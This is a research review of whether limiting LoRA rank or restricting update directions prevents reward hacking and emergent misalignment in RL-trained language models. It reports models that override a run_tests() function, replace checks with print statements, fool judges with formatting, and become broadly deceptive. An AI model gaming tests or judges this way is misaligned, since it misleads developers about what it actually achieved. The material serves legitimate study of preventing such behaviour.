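In Kazakov and Javat's mathematics experiments, LoRA's accuracy fell from 79.3% at rank 1 to 4.7% at rank 128, which seems to favor low ranks. In an ICML abstract, they attributed the collapse to a kind of hacking, in which high-rank adapters let training satisfy the reward through "degenerate solutions" that bypass coherent reasoning. If they are right, this would be strong evidence that a low rank can prevent hacking.

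The reward left some room for degenerate solutions, because a model could earn points for formatting without solving a problem. According to Kazakov and Javat's full paper, a correct answer earned 1 point and good formatting earned up to 0.75, half for closing the reasoning section properly and half for writing anything after it.

The collapsed models may have relied on the formatting bonus, but this earned them less reward than solving problems would have. A model that formats every response correctly and solves 79% of problems earns about 1.54 points per response, while one that solves 4.7% earns at most about 0.80.

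The full paper drops the claim about degenerate solutions and describes the collapse as a limit on stable training. Its main new evidence comes from varying the batch size, the number of responses that each training step averages over. Each run went through the training problems once, so larger batches meant fewer steps. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| LoRA rank | 674 steps, batch size 64 | 337 steps, batch size 128 | 168 steps, batch size 256 |
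|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 128 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

At the largest batch size, the adapters of rank 64 and above stayed near zero from the start. They never learned the task, whereas in overoptimization, performance improves early and then declines. Kazakov and Javat repeated the runs at ranks 64 and 256 with a second random seed and got nearly the same results, but they did not repeat the run at rank 128.

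Higher ranks may need more steps before they begin to improve, which could explain much of this pattern. Rank 8 also did much worse with fewer steps. Kazakov and Javat argue that the number of steps isn't the only cause, because low ranks kept learning with the same number, but higher ranks could still start more slowly. Training a rank-128 adapter for several times as long would help settle the question.

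Several other results count against hacking as the explanation:

- Full fine-tuning restricts the update least, so it should have found any degenerate solution open to a rank-128 adapter. It reached 77.3%.
- QuanTA, the adapter that can make high-rank changes with few parameters, reached 84.0%.
- Llama-3.1-8B scored no higher than 3.9% with any adapter. Scores near zero are therefore what this training produces when a model fails to learn, even at a low rank.
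- The abstract blamed updates concentrated in a few directions. But the full paper finds that the failed rank-256 update was spread over more directions than the successful rank-64 one, with an effective rank of about 18 compared with 14.

High ranks also work in other set-ups. Gernitis's rank-256 adapters matched full fine-tuning when the reward was for correct answers. Kazakov and Javat note that Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, and they attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule.

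Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate at every rank, which might also have affected their results. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the best learning rate in RL falls as rank rises, roughly in proportion to 1/√r, if the factor that scales the adapter stays constant. Kazakov and Javat divided that factor by the rank, so they may not have needed to lower the learning rate at higher ranks. It is unclear whether their learning rate was too high, too low, or about right for the larger adapters.

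A run that fails to learn is also easy to notice, whereas a successful hack produces a high reward and looks like progress.

### LoRA as a substitute for the KL penalty

Learned reward models are easier to exploit than mathematics checkers, so they better test whether LoRA alone can restrain a model. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model against a reward model built from human preferences. They used PPO, an RL algorithm older than GRPO, with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices.

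Other language models judged quality by comparing each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The win rate was not used in training, so it can serve as a rough measure of true reward, although the judging models may share some of the reward model's biases.

| Model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 37.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with KL penalty | 46.7 |
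| LoRA with the same KL penalty | 47.5 |
| LoRA with no penalty | 48.2 |
| LoRA with a Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8 |

Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate when the model was trained with LoRA. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA keeps the model close enough to its starting point by leaving most weights unchanged. But the best result still came from adding a penalty, this one based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the trained and starting models with their average.

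They could not test their explanation because they lacked the hardware for full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning result comes from a model released by another team, which had trained it with a KL penalty. Without a fully fine-tuned model trained with no penalty, they cannot tell whether LoRA made the penalty unnecessary or whether this task never needed one.

The second possibility is plausible. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so removing it should do little harm in a run that ends before overoptimization begins. Sun and colleagues reported results from the point where win rates leveled off, after rising for about 100 steps. A longer run might have shown whether LoRA without a penalty eventually overoptimizes.

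In the most encouraging result, Sun and colleagues report that PPO made answers less factual and that training with LoRA largely avoided this. A reward model can easily miss factual errors, so the small update might have reduced an unwanted effect of RL without lowering the win rate. The same lack of a matched full fine-tuning run limits this evidence.

Sun and colleagues also found that lowering the adapter's scaling parameter α from 64 to 1 reduced the win rate by about six points, even though the rank and the number of trained parameters stayed the same. Rank alone therefore doesn't determine how strongly LoRA restrains a model.

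Rottman and colleagues later also removed the KL penalty from LoRA training with little effect on accuracy, but they trained on mathematics problems rather than against a learned reward model. A better replication of Sun and colleagues' work would train models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning against the same reward model, each with and without a KL penalty, until the true reward falls.

### Side effects of small updates in image generators

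Experiments on image generators offer clearer evidence about side effects. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering vectors could reproduce what RL had taught these generators. The models they studied turn random noise into an image over many steps, guided by a written prompt.

One model was SD3.5-M, a version of Stable Diffusion. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a rank-32 LoRA adapter for it that raised its score on PickScore, a reward model that predicts which images people will prefer. The adapter had 18.8 million trained parameters. Meral and colleagues replaced it with 188 steering vectors that had about 289,000 parameters in total, 65 times fewer. They trained the vectors to make the original model's output match the RL-tuned model's output, without using the reward.

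RL had made the images less colorful and less varied. The table shows whether the vectors reproduced these effects. "Color energy" measures how much color varies within an image, and "variety" measures how much images generated from the same prompt differ. Both measures equal 1 for the original model.

| Model | Gain in PickScore | Color energy | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained by RL, with KL penalty | 1.560 | 0.550 | 0.517 |
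| Vectors fitted to that model | 1.416 | 0.542 | 0.522 |
| LoRA trained by RL, no KL penalty | 1.693 | 0.379 | 0.456 |
| Vectors fitted to that model | 1.612 | 0.377 | 0.457 |

The vectors reproduced 91% of the reward gain in the first case and 95% in the second, with nearly identical losses of color and variety. Using 65 times fewer parameters therefore did not prevent the side effects. The KL penalty made much more difference, as the model trained with it kept considerably more color and somewhat more variety but gained about 8% less reward.

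These side effects are not clear cases of reward hacking. To test whether dull colors alone explained the higher scores, Meral and colleagues applied a similar color change to the original images, which produced only 8% of the gain. In a small study, human raters also preferred the steered images to the originals 64% of the time. The reward seems to reflect something people liked but to leave out color and variety.

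Meral and colleagues trained the fitted vectors to copy a model that already had these side effects, so it is not surprising that the vectors reproduced them. This shows that a small update can produce the side effects, but not that RL would lead to them if it trained only the vectors. RL might have raised the score another way.

To test whether RL could find such vectors, the researchers started them at zero and trained them on the reward alone. The vectors achieved 103.6% of the LoRA models' gain on PickScore and 104.6% of their gain on a reward for writing requested text correctly. Human raters found the images about as good as those from the LoRA models. RL can therefore exploit whatever a learned reward favors without an input-dependent adapter. However, the table's figures for color and variety come from the fitted vectors, so they don't show whether RL on vectors alone causes the same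 losses.

A fixed vector can help a model write different words for different prompts because the frozen model does the prompt-specific processing. The vectors change the information that the image part of the model reads from the text part, and the model's existing attention mechanism combines this change with the prompt. Restoring the original text information at that point removed about 80% of the vectors' gain in writing text.

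Vectors did less well when the model had to learn something new. Meral and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to teach an image model six fictional people, then fitted steering vectors and equally small LoRA adapters to the result. The vectors reproduced 68–83% of the improvement in likeness, compared with 81–91% for the adapters. With other new subjects, the vectors captured the general appearance but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat.

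This suggests that a vector, like a prefix, would be worse at learning an unfamiliar hack than at eliciting a familiar one. But the vectors still learned most of the new content, and the small LoRA adapters learned more.

### Coding tasks with tests that a model can rewrite

Several research teams study reward hacking with programming tasks in which a model can replace the tests. The researchers can measure hacking directly by running a hidden copy of the original tests.

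Aria Wong developed one such set-up, which other teams already use, according to Manifund's *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*. The prompt states that a function called run_tests() will check the model's program, but not that the model can define this function itself and so replace the real tests. The model gets the full reward for either solving the problem or passing its own version of the tests.

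Wong trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and rank-32 LoRA. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses. Each training step used 256 responses, so an attempt would have appeared about once every four steps. Hacking still became more common than honest success within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model hacked in about 79% of responses to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still tried to replace the tests. A model trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

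Rank-32 LoRA therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning a hack that it almost never produces at first. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses nearly the same set-up, again with rank-32 LoRA on Qwen3-4B. An outside user reports on Manifund's page that Wong's results replicate, but another user saw almost no hacking in one run.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied four models in a similar set-up. The table shows how often each model hacked when it could rewrite the tests, and how often it solved problems when it couldn't.

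| Model | Hacked (%) | Solved honestly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 14.0 |

Phi-4-mini learned to program less well when it learned to hack. It solved 1.2% of problems when it trained with access to the tests, compared with 15.2% when it trained without access. It also scored 57.3% instead of 68.2% on a separate programming test.

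These may be further examples of hacking with LoRA, although Wu and Tang don't include a LoRA rank in their list of training settings. Their learning rate, batch size and number of steps match Wong's, and that learning rate would be high for full fine-tuning. The hacking rates for Qwen3-4B are also almost identical.

Wu and Tang's experiments suggest a way a small update could make hacking worse. At first, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B often tried to rewrite the tests, but their own programs failed the new tests. They went back to trying to solve the problems but rarely succeeded, so they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

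The switch back to hacking depended on how often honest attempts earned reward. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking. In another test, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

A small update could have a similar effect if it limited learning to program more than learning to cheat. Programming draws on many skills, while replacing a test with a print statement is simple. The restricted model would then earn fewer rewards from honest solutions, so hacking would have a larger advantage. On easier tasks, where even a restricted model can succeed honestly, update size might make little difference.

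None of these coding experiments compares several update sizes, so they show that models can learn to hack with LoRA, but not whether LoRA reduces hacking. Researchers could test this by training the same model at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, choosing a suitable learning rate for each, and comparing hacking among models that legitimately solve the same number of problems. This would be fairly cheap, since one of Wong's runs takes about three hours on four high-end GPUs, and the whole project, which tested many ways to prevent hacking, cost $7,909 in computing and related fees.

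### Small updates that cause broad misalignment

Learning a hack can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Wu and Tang cite earlier work in which learning to hack rewards led to wider misbehavior, including deception. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

A small update can cause emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause this in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning also caused it.

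In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a single direction in the model's activations linked to the misbehavior. Adding a vector in this direction made the original model misbehave. Removing the direction from other misaligned models greatly reduced their misbehavior, even when those models were trained on different data or used larger adapters.

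A tight limit on an update might even favor general misbehavior over a narrow fault. A model can fit examples of bad medical advice by becoming harmful in general or only on medical questions. The narrow solution requires the model to recognize the topic as well as change its answer. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), the same research group produced narrowly misaligned models by adding a KL penalty on unrelated topics, and found that the general solution fit the training data better for an update of a given size.

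Suppose an update along the general direction needs a norm of 1 to fit the examples, while the narrow solution needs a norm of 2. A norm limit of 1.5 would then allow only the general solution. A steering vector has the further disadvantage that it can produce a narrow effect only if later layers respond to it differently on different topics.

A low rank doesn't force a model to learn only the general behavior. Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined a model with nine rank-1 adapters and found that six contributed to general misalignment, while two mainly affected medical answers.

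A model that learns to reward hack might replace the tests only when a programming prompt names the testing function, or it might become more willing to take shortcuts of every kind. Wu and Tang found some evidence of a general tendency. They used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to identify a direction associated with taking shortcuts. Activations along this direction rose as the models learned to hack, and distinguished hacked responses from others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97. Directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality, did little better than chance.

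If hacking relies on such a general direction, even one steering vector might strengthen it. But the experiments on harmful advice used supervised fine-tuning, and they don't show that misbehavior spreads more as updates get smaller. Researchers could test this in RL by training models with different update sizes until they hack equally often on programming tasks, then comparing how often they cheat or deceive on unrelated tasks.

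## Experiments that restrict the direction of an update

Limiting the rank of a LoRA adapter did not stop models from learning to reward hack, and training could still choose the few directions in which the adapter acted. Some researchers therefore choose the directions in advance. Some confine the update to directions they trust or can interpret, while others block only a few directions linked to unwanted behavior. Both approaches require something that a rank limit does not, such as a dictionary of concepts, clean training examples or an idea of what could go wrong.

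### Training through a dictionary

Ferrao and colleagues call their method feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL). It acts at layer 12 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. The model's weights stay frozen, and so does a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had already trained for that layer. For each token, FSRL takes four steps:

1. The autoencoder converts the activation x into a list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero.
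2. A trained adapter reads the same activation and computes a list of changes, v, with one entry per feature.
3. FSRL adds v to f, sets any negative strengths to zero, and converts the result back into an activation.
4. It adds back the part of x that the dictionary could not reproduce, so an adapter that changes nothing leaves the model exactly as it was.

The adapter computes the changes as

v = sign(z) · max(|z| − τ, 0), where z = Wx + b.

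Training adjusts W, b and the thresholds τ. If a feature's threshold is 0.5, a z of 0.8 strengthens the feature by 0.3, a z of −0.8 weakens it by 0.3, and a z of 0.4 does not change it. A penalty on the sum of the absolute changes pushes more of them to zero. After training, the adapter changed an average of 95 of about 65,000 features per token in the 2-billion-weight model, and 58 of about 16,000 in the 9-billion-weight model.

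The adapter is still large. W contains 65,536 × 2,304 numbers (about 151 million) for the smaller model and 16,384 × 3,584 (about 59 million) for the larger one. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on all the matrices of an 8-billion-weight model has only about 3 million.

Ferrao and colleagues prove that, for a single token, FSRL has the same effect on the next matrix as a constant shift plus a LoRA update whose rank is at most the number of changed features. But the set of changed features varies from token to token, so across a whole text the adapter can act in many more than 95 directions.

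Despite the method's name, the model did not learn from answers it wrote itself. The adapter learned from pairs of existing answers, using an objective called SimPO (simple preference optimization). Let m be the average log probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. With the settings used here, the loss on each pair is

ln(1 + e^(5 − 10m)).

A model that assigned both answers the same probability would have m = 0 and a loss of about 5.0. A reward model labeled the pairs, so this preference loss is a proxy for quality, and a lower loss corresponds to a higher proxy reward.

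### Lower preference loss and worse answers

The table compares FSRL with full fine-tuning on the same objective. The last three columns give percentage scores on grade-school math (GSM8K), TruthfulQA and MMLU.

| Model | Preference loss | Math | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, before training | 6.99 | 53.45 | 55.77 | 30.11 |
| 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 4.40 | 61.35 | 50.28 |
| 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 7.05 | 56.10 | 41.95 |
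| 9B, before training | 6.09 | 75.73 | 61.02 | 33.86 |
| 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 77.78 | 59.4 | 58.24 |
| 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 0.00 | 62.08 | 43.69 |

In the smaller model, the math score fell 46 points with FSRL and 49 with full fine-tuning. FSRL also reduced the preference loss by less, so its slightly better math score may only mean that it learned less.

In the larger model, FSRL reached a lower preference loss than full fine-tuning but solved no math problems. Ferrao and colleagues trained the smaller full fine-tuning baseline themselves, but the larger one is a public model from SimPO's developers. Differences in training could therefore explain why full fine-tuning ruined math performance in the smaller model but not in the larger one. The public model still shows that a model can learn these preferences without losing its math ability.

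Using fewer directions did not guarantee less forgetting, as a closer comparison with an earlier version of the FSRL adapter shows. On the smaller model, the earlier version reached a loss of 2.60, almost the same as the final version's 2.58, but it kept a math score of 44.05. It changed 360 features per token, nearly four times as many as the final version. It also used a different dictionary and allowed negative feature strengths, so the number of features may not explain the difference in math scores. A third version, which could only strengthen features, changed 930 per token and scored 30.40 on math.

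The MMLU scores before training are suspiciously low, since guessing gives 25%. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 48% and 60% for other fine-tuned versions of the smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, measured with the same testing software. In Ferrao and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning raised the models' scores by 20 and 24 points, to roughly those levels. Preference training is unlikely to have taught the models that much history or chemistry. More likely, the models handled the test's format poorly before preference training, which happened to fix the problem. FSRL's gains on MMLU are therefore weak evidence that it improved the models' knowledge.

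The damage went beyond lower math scores, which a formatting problem could also have caused. The FSRL models ran words together, scattered bold markers through their answers and sometimes switched languages. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, the smaller model's win rate fell from 8.48% to 0.98% and the larger model's from 34.71% to 0.20%. The proxy improved while the quality of the answers collapsed, so a restriction to about 60 directions at a time did not prevent overoptimization.

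Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed some features to extreme strengths, because SimPO has no KL penalty. Lowering the learning rate did not help much. FSRL's sparsity penalty discourages large changes, but it was ten times weaker for the larger model, whose answers deteriorated most.

### Style as a shortcut

A dictionary of features makes it easier to see how training lowered a model's loss. Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features by their written descriptions. "Style" features covered punctuation, lists and other formatting, while "alignment" features covered ideas such as honesty, ethics and refusal. FSRL raised the share of style features among active features from 19% to about 50% in the smaller model, and from 12% to 42% in the larger one. The share of alignment features roughly halved in both models.

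They then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time. In the smaller model, switching off the style changes raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, about the loss of a model with no preference between the answers, while switching off the alignment changes raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes, although the style group had fewer features.

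Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", because the model lowered its loss mainly by changing how answers looked. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that style dominated the features that separate preferred from rejected answers. Both teams used versions of the same preference dataset, so a model trained on other data might learn other shortcuts.

The label "style" is imprecise, since the sorting agreed only moderately with a person's judgment in most cases. In the smaller model, these features accounted for about half of the total feature strength on ordinary math and knowledge questions, compared with 16–21% in the larger one. Switching them off therefore probably disrupts more than formatting.

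Finally, Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not change the style features.

| Model and adapter | Preference loss | Math | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, all features | 2.58 | 7.05 | 56.10 | 0.98 |
| 2B, no style features | 3.90 | 1.97 | 60.13 | 2.93 |
| 9B, all features | 2.46 | 0.00 | 62.08 | 0.20 |
| 9B, no style features | 2.62 | 18.57 | 62.80 | 5.57 |

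In the larger model, blocking style features restored some math ability and answer quality while barely raising the loss. Blocking selected directions can therefore help in cases where limiting the number of directions does not. But the win rate was still far below the original 34.71%, so the adapter was still lowering the loss in other ways that reduced quality.

The dictionary's size may be part of the reason. Even without its 1,889 style features, the larger model's dictionary has about 14,500 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so combinations of the remaining directions can generally approximate the missing ones. The sparsity penalty discourages these combinations but does not rule them out.

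### Softer limits and missing controls

A strict limit on direction can also increase forgetting. Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, used a dictionary to guide ordinary LoRA training. They first found the concepts that most affect the loss on the new task. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those concepts' directions, their first penalty is

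‖(I − UUᵀ)BA‖²,

which measures how much of the update BA writes outside those directions. A second penalty keeps other frequently active concepts near their original strengths.

With both penalties, a Llama-3.1-8B model scored 43.5% on a trivia test after instruction tuning, compared with 27.6% for plain LoRA. In image classification experiments, average retention of old abilities rose from 74.1% to 80.2%, while accuracy on the new task stayed about the same. This suggests that the penalties give a better trade-off between learning and retention than plain LoRA, rather than just reducing learning.

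When Kowsar and colleagues instead forced the whole update into the task directions, the model retained less than with plain LoRA, and adding the second penalty recovered only part of the difference. One reason is that concept directions overlap. If the unit vector that measures an unrelated concept has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a task direction, a change of 10 along the task direction shifts the measured strength of that concept by 3, even when the update writes only along the task direction.

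Dictionaries can also restrict steering vectors. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, trained one list of feature changes to make a Gemma model follow the customs of particular countries, and applied the list to every input. On Portuguese-language questions that named the country, average accuracy was 44.0%, compared with 31.2% for an ordinary trained steering vector and 42.8% for a vector computed from averages, without training. The method caused no measurable loss on MMLU, although multiple-choice tests can miss damage to longer answers.

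The list's advantage over the ordinary trained vector may not come from meaningful concepts. The list has many more trained numbers, one per dictionary feature. Its effect also varies with the input, because a negative entry can only remove strength that a feature already has.

A random dictionary of the same size would be a useful control, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders whose directions stayed close to random starting values performed competitively on several standard measures. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used a related control, restricting training to the 16 directions along which the model's activations vary most, to match the number of dictionary features active for each image. Ferrao and colleagues compared FSRL with steering vectors computed from averages, whose loss never fell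 below 5.39, but that comparison does not test whether FSRL needed a learned dictionary.

### Projecting updates onto trusted directions

Researchers can also find directions by training briefly on data with no loophole. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that one dominant direction per weight matrix accounts for most of what RL teaches a model. The paper compares that direction at steps 20 and 80 of training. The average similarity was around 0.8 in a run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking, where the similarity in some layers fell below 0.1.

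This is a correlation based on two kinds of run. The dominant direction might also turn when a model learns a second legitimate skill, so a turn does not necessarily indicate hacking.

Their method, trusted-direction projection, begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. For each weight matrix, it takes the resulting change and finds the K strongest output directions, u₁ to u_K, with singular values σ₁ to σ_K. If U is the matrix with these directions as columns and G is the gradient during later RL, training uses

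G′ = UΛUᵀG

in place of G. Here Λ is a diagonal matrix of weights αᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K), which add up to one. Uᵀ measures how much of the gradient lies along each trusted direction, Λ scales those amounts, and U turns them back into an update. The projection restricts what the update writes to the layer's output, but not which inputs it responds to.

Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with math problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

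| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization both steer training toward solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Neither kept the model from reward hacking here.

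With ordinary RL, the proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. With rank-1 projection, it did not reach that level in 400 steps, while ranks 5 and 10 delayed hacking until about step 200. If the stated batch size counts answers, as is common, each step covered 256 problems and two epochs took about 190 steps. The table's final column would then show results from just before hacking began at ranks 5 and 10, so it may overstate how well those ranks prevent it.

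Shrinking the gradient might explain some of the delay. If the K singular values are equal, each weight is 1/K, so rank 10 shrinks even the trusted part of the gradient tenfold. Rank 1 keeps the trusted part at full size but discards everything else. If the gradient had a random direction in a 2,048-dimensional output space, about 1/45 of its length would remain. Real gradients probably line up better with the trusted directions, but some shrinkage is still likely.

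The effect of shrinking the gradient depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, it is like lowering the learning rate. Adam would cancel much of the shrinkage because it divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. But scaling each weight separately would also push the update partly outside the trusted directions.

The flat true reward is also hard to interpret by itself, because a model that barely changed would have one too. The slightly higher peaks suggest that the projected models learned something useful. But rank 10's peak is only 0.036 above that of ordinary RL, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.013 if the test used all 1,498 held-out problems and scored each as right or wrong.

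Deng and colleagues describe their study as preliminary, and they did not compare projection with plain LoRA, a lower learning rate or a random set of directions of equal rank. The random set would be the most informative comparison, because it would shrink the gradient without using any knowledge of clean training. If it delayed hacking just as long, the delay could not be attributed to the choice of trusted directions.

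The method also needs clean examples that resemble the real task. A developer who has them could instead use some to measure true reward during ordinary RL and stop training when it peaks. That would have given a score of 0.505 here, compared with 0.510 to 0.529 for the projected models after two epochs. Projection would be more valuable if it allowed much longer training with continued improvement, but this experiment does not establish that it does.

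### Blocking unwanted concepts

A developer can block a few directions and leave the rest open, instead of choosing where an update may act. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) used this method to prevent emergent misalignment. The training data was insecure code, which normally also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

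One version of the method first fine-tunes the model normally and measures how its activations change. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which the changes vary most. Researchers read the texts that score highest and lowest on each direction and pick the directions that seem related to unwanted concepts, such as crime, violence or secrecy. Another version picks such directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

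The researchers then start again from the original model and remove these directions while fine-tuning it. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unwanted directions, each activation h becomes

h − VVᵀh.

During training, the model cannot use the removed part to fit the data, and gradients cannot flow through it. Unlike FSRL with its style features removed, this method blocks every combination of the chosen directions at that point in the model. After training, the model runs without any intervention.

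With principal components, the method reduced harmful answers 18-fold in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 6-fold in a Mistral model with 24 billion. Both could still write insecure code, as the training intended. Models that were instead trained on fewer examples gave more harmful answers when their code was equally insecure, so the method's benefit did not come from learning less. Blocking random directions, or the strongest ones, worked less well than blocking those the researchers had chosen.

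This is the clearest evidence so far that restricting an update's direction can improve a trade-off, but it comes from supervised training. No scorer rewarded the unwanted behavior, and the model could fit the data without it. In RL, a hack may earn reward that no other behavior can easily replace, which would make training more likely to produce the hack despite the restriction.

The method needs no examples of harmful answers, but someone has to recognize which concepts to block. kh4dien and colleagues found this difficult when the wanted and unwanted concepts were similar, as with two related grammar rules. They also warn that a model might recover a blocked concept through directions they missed, or learn a different bad behavior that nobody anticipated.

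### A removable adapter for hacks

Gradient routing lets the model learn the hack in a part that developers can later remove. Training sends the gradients from labeled examples of bad behavior to that part. Once that part produces the behavior, training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it, and unlabeled examples may also mainly update that part.

In 2026, an independent researcher tested a version that did not need labels for the model's answers. The experiment used Wong's coding task, in which Qwen3-4B can replace the tests that check its program. The researcher wrote or generated paired examples of honest and hacked solutions and computed the average difference in their activations. The researcher then started training two LoRA adapters with opposite signs of that difference, hoping that one would absorb the hack.

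With both adapters active, the trained model hacked in 52.9% of cases. Resetting the adapter meant to absorb the hack lowered this to 19.5%. After the reset, the model solved 17.2% of the problems. Methods that use labeled examples have removed nearly all hacking.

The choice of direction probably did not cause most of the reduction. When the researcher reversed the signs, the final model hacked in 22% of cases and solved 15%, almost the same as with the original signs. The test used only 32 problems, so the small difference could easily be chance. Resetting any half of what the model learned might remove much of a hack.

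Such tests can be misleading without an unrelated direction for comparison. In an earlier set-up, the researcher mixed hacked solutions from another model into the training data and used the direction to route gradients. Hacking fell from 32.3% to zero, but a direction based on the difference between vampires and werewolves worked equally well. Apparently, almost any meaningful direction could separate the other model's text from Qwen's own, so the result was little evidence that the direction could identify hacks.

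Starting an adapter in a chosen direction restricts the update less than projection does, because training can still move the adapter away from that direction. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) starts a LoRA adapter in safety-related directions taken from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

### Restraints that leave the weights free

Some recent methods reduce hacking without limiting which weights or directions can change. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty on the prompt but not on the model's answers. A language model predicts each next token as it processes a prompt, and the penalty keeps those predictions close to the starting model's.

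Across three tasks, hack rates stayed below 3% with this penalty, compared with up to 100% in standard training, and true accuracy was the same or better. In a separate test, swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking or reduce it. This suggests that learning to hack partly involves a change in how the model processes the task. The penalty requires a copy of the starting model but no clean data, dictionary or description of the hack.

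A developer who knows a direction linked to hacking can use it to adjust the reward signal. Wu and Tang score each answer along their shortcut direction during GRPO and standardize the scores within each group. They then subtract a penalty from the advantage of answers that score above average. Answers with low scores get no bonus, since a bonus could teach the model to lower its score for its own sake. The model might still learn hacks that score low along the chosen direction.

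Gradient regularization requires even less prior knowledge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the model to maximize

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favors solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. The reasoning is that similar answers usually deserve similar rewards. If the proxy gives very different scores to nearly identical answers, at least one of those scores is probably wrong, and a model that depends on such a jump is probably exploiting an error.

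Qwen2.5 models were trained on grade-school math with a language model as the judge. Without restrictions on its updates, the model with 0.5 billion weights learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. In separate experiments, models were trained against a reward model and scored by how often another language model preferred their answers to reference answers.

| Method | Math accuracy, 0.5B | Math accuracy, 1.5B | Win rate, 1.5B | Win rate, 3B |
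|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped the runs behind these win rates early, including those without a penalty, and tuned the strength of each kind of penalty. Both penalties therefore achieved more than early stopping alone, whereas Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works much like early stopping.

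Another of their experiments suggests that a model need not stay close to its starting point. They periodically reset the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the current model instead of the original one. On a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-weight model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no strength of the ordinary penalty did as well.

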